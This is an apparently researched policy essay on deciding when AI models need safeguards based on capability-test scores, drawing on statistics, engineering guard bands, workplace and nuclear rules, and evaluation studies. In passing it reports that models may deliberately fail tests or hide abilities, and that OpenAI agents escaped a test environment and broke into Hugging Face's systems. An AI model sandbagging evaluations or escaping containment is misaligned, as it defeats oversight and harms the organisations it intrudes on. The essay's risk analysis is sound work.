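The normal curve is a rough guide with so few tasks, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the average of a large number of independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that AI tests rarely meet these conditions and recommends Bayesian intervals, among other methods, for small samples. An exact Bayesian calculation from the flat prior barely changes the earlier figures. It gives 17.4% for 17 of 40 and 2.9% for 68 of 160, and action still starts at 15 without the allowances. With the allowances, however, it gives a *p* of 6.8% for a score of 9 out of 40, so action starts at 9 and the 25% model sets off the alert in 70% of runs instead of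 56%.

Fixed allowances also treat the size of the error as known. If the developer's figure of 16 points has a standard error of 8 points, action starts at 7 out of 40. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a case in which better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at one kind of hacking task from 5% to 71%. They also doubt that progress will be gradual enough for a buffer to work, since a model could acquire the dangerous ability at the same time as the weaker one that was supposed to give warning.

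### Guard bands

Engineers who check products against a limit have a standard way to handle this problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), starts with "simple acceptance", under which a product passes if its measured value is within the limit. The buyer and the seller share the consequences of mistakes. When a measurement is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%.

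A guard band moves the acceptance line inside the limit. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty, which corresponds to the standard error in the example. If the error follows a normal curve, any product that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaching the limit. But the factory also rejects more good products because the accepted range is narrower. OIML notes that moving the line can make one kind of mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

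One of the guide's examples is an electronic component, a Zener diode, whose measured breakdown voltage is within its limit by 0.07 volts, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts. This gives it a 92% chance of meeting the specification. Simple acceptance would pass it, but a buyer who considered accepting a bad diode 20 times as costly as rejecting a good one would reject it, because its 8% chance of failure is above the 4.8% threshold that this cost ratio implies.

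*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes guard bands as implicit approximations to the cost-based rule. The relative costs of the two mistakes can therefore be worked out from the width of the band. Allowing at most a 2.3% chance that an item is bad is right if accepting a bad item costs about 43 times as much as rejecting a good one. In the 40-task example, a ratio of 20 calls for a band 1.67 standard errors wide, or nearly 13 points, which puts the line at about 37%, the same score of 15 out of 40 as before. A developer that published the width of its safety buffer would therefore also reveal how it weighs the two mistakes.

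Two features of the engineering practice are missing from the AI version. The guide assumes inspectors have corrected for every known bias in their instruments, so the band has to cover only the remaining uncertainty. AI developers have no reliable correction for weak elicitation, and a band based on the standard error alone would not account for it. Inspectors in legal metrology have also limited the uncertainty itself, accepting a measuring instrument under the simple rule only if the test's uncertainty, taken at two standard deviations, was at most a third of the instrument's maximum permitted error. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum number of test tasks required before a model could pass.

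### Who has to prove what

ISO (1998), the international standards body, notes in its rules for inspecting workpieces that a measurement near a limit can't prove whether or not an item conforms. It advises the supplier and the customer to agree beforehand on what to do in such cases. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* contains no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. Gekker and colleagues want AI developers to settle their thresholds while designing the tests, because disputes do more damage once the results are in.

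Suppose everyone agrees to require 95% confidence on the 40-task test. The developer can then rule out the capability if the model solves 14 tasks or fewer, and establish it if the model solves 26 or more. Scores from 15 to 25, including the 17 in the example, are borderline.

A policy that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model without them, so the model with 17 gets safeguards. The same model gets none if the policy requires safeguards only once tests have established the capability, because the burden then falls on whoever wants the safeguards. Each policy assumes how bad one error is relative to the other. Requiring 95% confidence that a model has the capability before adding safeguards makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as a false clearance. Requiring 95% confidence before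 clearing a model makes sense if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards, which is close to the ratio in the example.

The burden of proof also affects how carefully a company will test. On a test of only 10 tasks, a developer would need a score of 2 or lower to rule out the capability and 8 or higher to establish it. A model with a true success rate of 60%, well above the threshold, would score below 8 in about 83% of runs, so it would usually go without safeguards if they were required only once the capability was established. It would score 2 or lower in about 1% of runs, so it would almost never go without them if they were required until the capability was ruled out. A company that has to establish the capability before acting therefore benefits from a short test, while one that has to rule it out to avoid safeguards has a reason to run more tasks.

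Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers cannot fully rule out a capability. When a model fails a task, a better prompt or more training might still have led to success, and testers have no principled way to know when they have tried hard enough. A strict requirement to rule out a capability would therefore put safeguards on every model. For misuse by people, however, testers only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They may manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. This only works if the company keeps the model's weights secret, and even then testers may not match a well-funded state. Testers who claim to have ruled out a capability with 95% confidence therefore also need to say which attackers they believe they outperformed.

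### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

#### Tasks that resemble each other

The standard error assumes that, given the model's overall success rate, its results on different tasks are independent. But test writers often produce several versions of the same problem, and a model that solves one will tend to solve the others. Suppose the 160 tasks are 40 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They then provide only as much information as 64 independent tasks. The standard error rises from 3.9 points to 6.2, *p* rises from 2.7% to about 11%, and the model needs safeguards after all. A developer that added 120 tasks but ignored the correlation would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need them.

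A more basic problem arises if the tasks differ from what attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a success rate on a standard set of questions predicts performance on similar questions, but real attacks don't come from that set. The error could go in either direction, and its size can't be inferred from the score. They also note that a model might recognise the test and deliberately fail. The formula would then give a falsely low *p*, and every additional task would make that estimate look more certain.

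#### The prior

A flat prior puts the chance that the model is above the threshold at 50% before testing. That is too high for a small model and possibly too low for the successor to a model that almost reached the threshold. If the developer had started with a chance of 10%, the score of 17 out of 40 would lower *p* to about 2%, and the model would not need safeguards. With a starting chance of 80%, *p* would be about 45%. The model would need safeguards if the starting chance were above about 20%.

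When a test has few tasks, the developer's prior beliefs about the model can decide the outcome, and a company that wants to release the model has a motive to choose a low prior. It could reduce this discretion by setting both the prior and the threshold before the test, and by basing the prior on how earlier models scored.

#### The size of the loss

*L* is the most disputed quantity in the formula. Estimating it requires deciding how likely attackers are to use the model, how many people they could hurt, and how to value those lives. Koessler and colleagues describe the balance between the two kinds of error as a normative choice and favour a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe and harder to reverse. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some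 regulators are also disproportionately strict about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

The exact calculation shows how much this matters for the 40-task test, without the allowances for elicitation and progress.

| Loss from a false clearance | Bar for *p* | Safeguards start at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times *C* | 16.7% | 17 of 40 |
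| 20 times *C* | 4.8% | 15 of 40 |
| 100 times *C* | 1.0% | 13 of 40 |
| 1,000 times *C* | 0.1% | 11 of 40 |

Raising the ratio from 20 to 1,000 moves the line by only four tasks, to 11. Keeping the ratio at 20 but allowing 10 points for weak elicitation also moves it to 11. In this example, a 50-fold disagreement about *L* therefore affects the line no more than a disagreement about whether to make that allowance. But if *L* is large enough, perhaps because it counts all future generations, safeguards are warranted at every score and the test no longer affects the decision.

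The decision also depends on whose loss the developer counts. The developer bears most of *C*, while most of *L* falls on the public. If the developer counted only a tenth of the loss, the ratio would be 2, the bar would rise to 33%, and the model that scored 17 out of 40 would go without safeguards. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are better placed than companies to set the balance.

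#### One loss for every false clearance

The formula uses the same *L* whether the model's true success rate is 51% or 95%. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) makes the same simplification for factories because it is easy to apply, but notes that the loss could vary continuously. If harm rises gradually with capability, an *L* based on a highly capable model overstates the danger in the example, because nearly all of the 17% probability above the threshold belongs to success rates between 50% and 60%. But a model at 49% would then do some harm too, which the formula leaves out. The first error overstates the expected harm and the second understates it, so the net effect depends on how steeply harm rises around the threshold.

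#### Counting the same fact twice

The rule requires *p* and *L* to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails in medicine when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The calculation then counts the chance of a clot twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm.

Some AI thresholds have the same structure. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, which already depends on how many attackers would use the model. If a developer estimated *p* for this threshold and then halved *L* because few attackers would use the model, it would count the same factor twice. In the example, this would raise the probability needed to justify safeguards from 4.8% to 9.1%, and a model that scored 15 out of 40 would lose its safeguards.

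Djulbegovic and colleagues propose to assume the condition is present and put the threshold on the risk of the outcome. A doctor should then treat when the risk without treatment exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the share of the risk it removes. For AI, if safeguards cost *C* and prevent 80% of the expected harm, a developer should apply them when that harm exceeds 1.25*C*. This avoids the double counting, but it turns the capability threshold into a risk threshold, and the developer would have to estimate the likelihood of harm directly.

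## Whether clearing a threshold should be enough

A model that tests on the safe side of its threshold can still need safeguards under a rule that weighs the harm of clearing a dangerous model against the burden of restricting a harmless one. Developers and their critics disagree about whether to add them. Some think a safe result should settle the matter, because safeguards on a harmless model protect nobody. Others think no test result can settle it. A compromise is to put light safeguards on every model and reserve heavier ones for models that reach a threshold.

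### The case for treating a clear result as final

An attacker cannot get an ability out of a model that does not have it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an "inability" safety case based on this point. If tests show that the model lacks the abilities a harm requires, the developer concludes that misuse is implausible and that "no mitigations are required".

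This conclusion holds only while the model stays the same. Google DeepMind therefore checks later versions for meaningful gains in capability and repeats the full assessment if a gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or compressed copy of a model that was below its High threshold.

Safeguards also burden the companies that adopt them. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. The blogger thezvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's aggressive biology filters came at substantial cost to the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by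 at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers widely have the same abilities. A hospital engineer checking whether a flaw in old software is exploitable asks much the same question as a criminal would. If a model is too weak to enable a serious attack but can help with routine repairs, blocking both does more harm than good. The company could give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a small organisation with no security team may never apply for it.

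A rule that requires safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold is also predictable. Engineers know when a safeguard has to be ready, and outsiders can check whether the company complied. The developer has a reason to pay for good tests, since the results determine which safeguards the model gets.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed extending this kind of rule to the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. A common standard would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones.

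A limit is predictable only if everyone measures it the same way. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words in a text, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

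People who think clearing a threshold should be enough can answer many worries about measurement error by adding a margin to the threshold. But this works only for errors that somebody has thought of and can roughly estimate. They also have to assume that one threshold suits every safeguard, although some safeguards are almost no burden and others delay a release by weeks.

### Harms below the line

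Small amounts of help can add up to a large harm if enough people get it. If ten attackers a year use a model that raises each one's chance of success by 20 percentage points, it causes two more successful attacks a year on average. A much weaker model that raises each one's chance by a tenth of a point causes just as many if 2,000 attackers use it.

This matters most for crimes that many people attempt, such as fraud. Far fewer people try to make biological weapons. If ten groups a year tried, the weaker model would add one successful attack per century, though even that could be too many if the attack killed millions.

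OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms that are immediate or impossible to repair, so it leaves out most harms of the first kind. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. A model that clears the framework's thresholds therefore still gets ordinary protections, and the dispute is about whether it should also get the stronger ones meant to prevent a catastrophe.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) recommend broader thresholds, covering eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, each with an adequate margin of safety. They also point out that models can be more dangerous together than alone. In a study they cite, a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A developer that tested only one agent at a time could therefore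 clear a model that would reach the threshold when users ran several agents together.

Risks from different companies also add up. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that their models cause a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. Every company could stay within its own limit while the total risk exceeded what any of them would accept.

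#### Models that nobody can recall

If a model is wrongly cleared, a company that runs it on its own computers can still add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses this option once it publishes the weights, because people can keep their copies. They can also remove the safeguards, as Google DeepMind notes in explaining why it protects its weights.

Adding safeguards to an open model that clears its threshold does little good. The useful precautions come before release, such as setting a lower threshold for open models or first offering the model as a hosted service for some months. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it says testers should then consider the additional training an attacker could do. Google DeepMind may approve an open release even above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Nobody can recall an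 open model, which is a good argument for a stricter test before release, but this does not show that hosted models need more safeguards after they clear a threshold.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Thresholds apply only to dangers that someone has foreseen. This is the central criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, in which Collman, Rogero and Brewer review frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated from 2023 to early 2025. The essay is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI.

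They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones it cannot yet detect. They find that most frameworks attempt the first task and a few make some progress on the second, but that the third is largely absent.

Google DeepMind wrote about the safeguards it would apply to models "reaching" a critical level. Collman and colleagues cite this wording as part of their evidence, and insert "assessed as" before "reaching" because the company can act only on what its tests find. The original wording doesn't account for a model that has the capability without anyone knowing. They argue that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but that companies treat the result as an upper bound when they clear a model. A model might also learn to hide an ability, which may leave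 testers little or no time to find it.

Their other main complaint is that the frameworks identify particular risks without estimating the total. Google DeepMind derived its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and kept that phrase in the 2026 version of its framework. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat that posed substantial risk, yet it also said that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues argue that a poor understanding of persuasion is a reason to give a wide estimate of its risk rather than leave it out.

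They also warn that the uncovered risk may be much larger than it looks. Attackers search for weak points, so a company that has secured 99% of the routes into a system might still stop only 1% of attacks. They propose that developers estimate the probability of harm from known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards, and stop when the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

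Developers have since adopted some of this. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, and since 2025 it has also called for better elicitation, or a conservative upper bound on ability, when a model might be underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's Risk Reports now assess the company's overall risk as well as the risk it adds to what others are doing, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These changes don't provide the probabilities that the critics asked for, and such estimates have the weaknesses that Koessler and colleagues describe. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if the company revises it, and that much of the point is to expose the number to criticism.

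Their argument is a convincing criticism of what companies claim to know, but it is less useful for deciding which models need safeguards. They write that mature industries assume "we have probably missed something important", but this is true of every model, including small ones that nobody worries about. A developer would need some idea of how much it tends to miss. It could start by counting how often it has reversed an earlier clearance or found a harm that none of its thresholds covered.

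Engineers also can't know what to filter if they haven't foreseen the danger. This is a reason to favour precautions that work against many dangers, such as monitoring, incident response and the ability to withdraw a model. Collman and colleagues would probably not be satisfied with these. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the current level of understanding, and they want companies to be able to stop.

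### Cheap safeguards always, costly ones by level

General precautions are often easy enough to apply to every model. If one safeguard is a tenth as burdensome as another and prevents the same harm, then under the cost-ratio rule it is worth applying at roughly a tenth of the probability of danger. A 1% chance that a model has a dangerous capability might therefore justify keeping records of suspicious accounts but not a six-week delay.

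The frameworks already work partly in this way. Anthropic described its approach to governing risk as "proportional" in the 2025 version of its policy. Google DeepMind recommends security levels for model weights using a scale from the research organisation RAND: level 2 with some additions for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams. It does not recommend more security for cyberattacks because automated defences and other adaptations could limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefit probably does not justify the harm to innovation. It accepts that level 4 may have substantial drawbacks.

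OpenAI's requirements also vary by the type of danger. According to AI Lab Watch's summary, a model that reaches the High threshold for biology needs security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before its release outside the company. A model that reaches the High threshold for AI research needs only the security controls.

Many safeguards cost a lot to build but much less to reuse. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it has already built and tested. Once a company has made a biology filter for its most capable model, the only downsides of applying it to a weaker model are the extra computing and the legitimate requests it blocks.

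Those blocked requests can still be a serious problem. Suppose users send a model 100 million legitimate requests a day and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, or 100,000. If ten attackers use the model that day, the filter blocks 10,000 legitimate requests for each attacker it might stop. Monitoring that flags suspicious accounts for later review does much less damage when it is wrong, so it is a better candidate for a safeguard that every model gets.

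After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. If this is the monitoring whose cost Constantin put at about 20%, OpenAI is applying a fairly expensive safeguard widely. Its willingness to pay for it suggests that the incident changed how much it trusts a good test result.

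Collman and colleagues point out that protections against users who try to trick a model into misbehaving tend to fail within days or even minutes of release. A weak filter could therefore reassure a company without protecting anyone. This matters little if the model truly lacks the dangerous capability, but if the company cleared the model by mistake, the filter is the only barrier. The company should therefore test even a cheap safeguard, and should not treat having one as a reason to test the model less.

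A company can also start preparing safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI does this when a model appears likely to cross one, without waiting for a formal decision. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. It said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. If scores can rise by 49 points in three months, a company that waits until a model reaches the threshold to start building safeguards may finish them too late.

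The main disadvantage of a graded system is that it creates more thresholds to argue about. Each one can produce borderline results, and a company may be tempted to describe an inconvenient safeguard as a costly one. Publishing each safeguard's cost and the level at which it becomes mandatory would make such claims easier to check.

### When a rival offers the same capability

Some people argue that even a dangerous model does not need strong safeguards if a rival offers a comparable one without them, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to the other. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. The argument applies even more easily to a model that clears its threshold, since it would add less harm when stronger models are already available.

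Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted versions of it for models that reach a threshold. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce it publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

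Google DeepMind's version has fewer conditions. When the company decides how much risk remains, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It can also accept less security for a model's weights than it normally recommends if the protection matches what others apply to similar models. The framework does not require the company to disclose that it relied on a rival's conduct or to stay ahead of that rival.

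One objection to judging a model by its marginal risk is that each developer can cite the others' models as a reason not to add safeguards. Suppose an unprotected model would raise each of 100 attackers' chance of success by one percentage point, so that one additional attack succeeds on average. Two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and attackers can switch freely between them. If only one company added safeguards, it would prevent nothing, because all 100 attackers would use the other model. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though effective safeguards at both would prevent the additional attack.

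OpenAI's condition requires it to stay more protective than the other developer. If two companies both followed this condition, they could not keep undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other's level of protection. But a careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind's security rule allows a company to match the others.

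These clauses also weaken a protection in the thresholds. Both companies use a fixed baseline to measure how much a model helps with weapons, so a rival's new model does not make their own models look less dangerous. But under these clauses, a rival's model can give them a reason to apply weaker safeguards to a model that has reached the threshold.

The argument also depends on how soon the rival catches up and how easily attackers can switch. In the example, if only 80 of the 100 attackers moved to the other company, safeguards at the first company would still prevent a fifth of the harm. Mathur reports that leading US companies are often a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Safeguards on the first model to reach a dangerous level could therefore protect the public for several months, even if every later model had none. Defenders could use that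 time to fix the flaws that the first model finds.

Marginal risk still matters, because a company that ignored it might spend heavily on preventing access to something anyone can download. Reporting it together with overall risk, as GovAI says Anthropic does, avoids the worst effect of the argument, because readers can see when every company's contribution looks small but the total is large. But the reports don't require anyone to act on that total. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its safeguards will work for society only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection, which requires a common standard or a regulator.

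### How other fields treat a result on the safe side

#### Reducing risk below the limit

British law requires employers to do more than bring a risk down to the limit of tolerability. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, they must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators also describe as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP among the criteria that AI companies could use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

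For a member of the public, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, which also applies to British nuclear plants. Between that and 1 in a million, an operator has to add any further safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that goes back to the 1949 case Edwards v National Coal Board. The duty still exists below 1 in a million, but regulators don't usually ask for more safeguards. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that if the risk to the public was high, the cost might have to be ten times the benefit before an operator could refuse a safeguard.

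Suppose 100 people near a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, and a new valve would halve that risk. Over 20 years the valve would prevent 100 × 1/40,000 × 20, or 0.05 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. With a factor of ten, the operator has to install the valve unless it costs more than ten times the benefit, or about £1 million.

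Under this rule, an AI developer whose model cleared a threshold would have to explain why it had left out each available safeguard. Google DeepMind already says safeguards should be proportionate to risk, but it describes this as balancing safety with innovation. The British test instead favours safety unless the costs far exceed the benefits.

The comparison fails on the calculation, because nobody can say that a biology filter would prevent, for example, 0.05 deaths. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability. But British operators often meet the duty by following recognised good practice, without a calculation. AI developers could do the same if they agreed on which safeguards every frontier model should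 have.

#### Action levels in the workplace

US workplace rules set an "action level", below the legal exposure limit, at which an employer has to start taking precautions. Crystalline silica, a dust that workers breathe in when they cut stone or concrete, can scar the lungs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits it to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift, and sets the action level at 25.

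In general industry, an employer on OSHA's regular monitoring schedule that measures between 25 and 50 has to measure again within six months. It must also offer free medical examinations to workers exposed at or above the action level for at least 30 days a year. Above 50, it has to reduce the dust and measure again within three months. A result just under the limit of 50 therefore isn't enough to end monitoring. The employer can stop only when two consecutive measurements taken at least a week apart are below 25, and it has to start again if conditions change.

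The lower level exists partly because exposure varies from day to day. A worker who breathes in 40 micrograms on Monday may breathe in 60 on Tuesday. OSHA also found that a significant risk of disease remained at 50. It chose 50 because that was the lowest level most affected workplaces could achieve.

An AI alert threshold set at half the score of a capability threshold would be much less meaningful than one set at half a dust limit. Twenty-five micrograms is half as much dust as 50, but a model that solves half as many tasks is not necessarily half as dangerous. The tasks it can't solve may be essential to an attack, or they may be easy for a person to do. An employer can also take more samples to estimate how exposure varies, but an AI developer can't correct for weak elicitation by taking more samples. The medical examinations are easier to adapt to AI. They are used to look for harm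 in people while exposure is still within the limit, and an AI company does something similar when it monitors how people use a model that cleared its threshold.

#### Alert and action limits in drug manufacture

Makers of sterile drugs count the microbes in the air of their clean rooms. Annex 1 of the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice sets an action limit of 10 colony-forming units per cubic metre of air in the room around the vial-filling area. A colony-forming unit is roughly one living microbe that can grow into a visible colony. In the filling area itself, the limit is zero growth. If a result exceeds an action limit, the manufacturer must find the cause and correct it.

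The manufacturer also sets its own alert level below the action limit, based on what it normally finds. If a room usually has no more than two units, the manufacturer might set the alert level at four. A result of five would require an assessment and follow-up, though not necessarily a correction. Manufacturers also have to look for trends, such as several alerts in a row. A room can therefore come under scrutiny even if no result reaches the action limit.

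This is the closest match to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. The company responds to an alert by investigating how close the model is to the critical level and drawing up a plan. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

A drug manufacturer can treat a rising trend as a sign that something has gone wrong, because its process is supposed to stay the same and thousands of measurements show what is normal. An AI developer has results from a few models and is trying to make each one more capable than the last, so it expects scores to rise and cannot treat every increase as a fault. It can still check whether scores are rising faster than its safety buffer allows, which Google DeepMind gives as a reason for testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds.

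Government inspectors also examine a drug manufacturer's records and can stop its production. Newman and colleagues observe that food and drug regulators do not let manufacturers be the only judges of safety, and want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as check the results. If no such body exists, a developer can raise its alert threshold after an alert without outside approval.

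## Experiments on how far tests can mislead

Any rule for acting on a test score depends on how far the score could be from the model's real ability. The worked example with 40 hacking tasks allowed 10 percentage points for weak elicitation, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured some of the real errors, and several are larger than 10 points.

### How much computing time changes a score

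Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model may use on a task. A model that reaches the cap fails, even if it would have solved the task with more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied how much the cap affects test results.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In half of those attempts, it was told after each answer whether that answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work when it ran short of memory.

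| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Cap in the experiment | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

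The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of 11 points either way. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the usual caps are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual cap.

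Hacking tests are the most relevant to safety thresholds. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and every model was still improving when it reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI ran a joint study with Irregular, a company that runs similar tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models in that study solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

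These longer runs cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Going much further would be expensive, because success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI reported in May 2026 that the longest task in its set takes a person 12 hours. But an increase makes sense, because longer tasks need more tokens and so are the first to be cut off by a low cap.

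Newer models gain more from a higher budget cap than older ones do. With the higher cap, the growth trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A developer that tests each new model under the same low cap could therefore underestimate how quickly its models are using up the safety buffer.

Some of these gains would not be available to an attacker. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained an average of 15.5 points when told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when not told. Hackers can usually see whether an intrusion has worked, but someone following laboratory instructions may not find out for days. Even in the tests without feedback, the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

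#### Better tools and further training

Tools can make a larger difference than computing time. In the hacking case mentioned earlier, better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%, and Barnett and Thiergart add that allowing several attempts raised it to 100%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers test AI, cites METR's 2024 finding that changing the elicitation mattered more on some tasks than changing the model version.

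McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods that work on any benchmark and did not train the models further, so the gains they found are a minimum. A determined attacker with access to a model's weights could train it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which includes further training in its tests and says that testers should match the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much computing power it would use for the training.

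### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An accurate test score can still be a poor predictor of harm. Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants worked by themselves for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks covered the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. As a stand-in for a pathogen, participants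 made a virus not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

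So few participants succeeded that three more finishing in the language-model group would have reversed the result, bringing the ratio to 1.38. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

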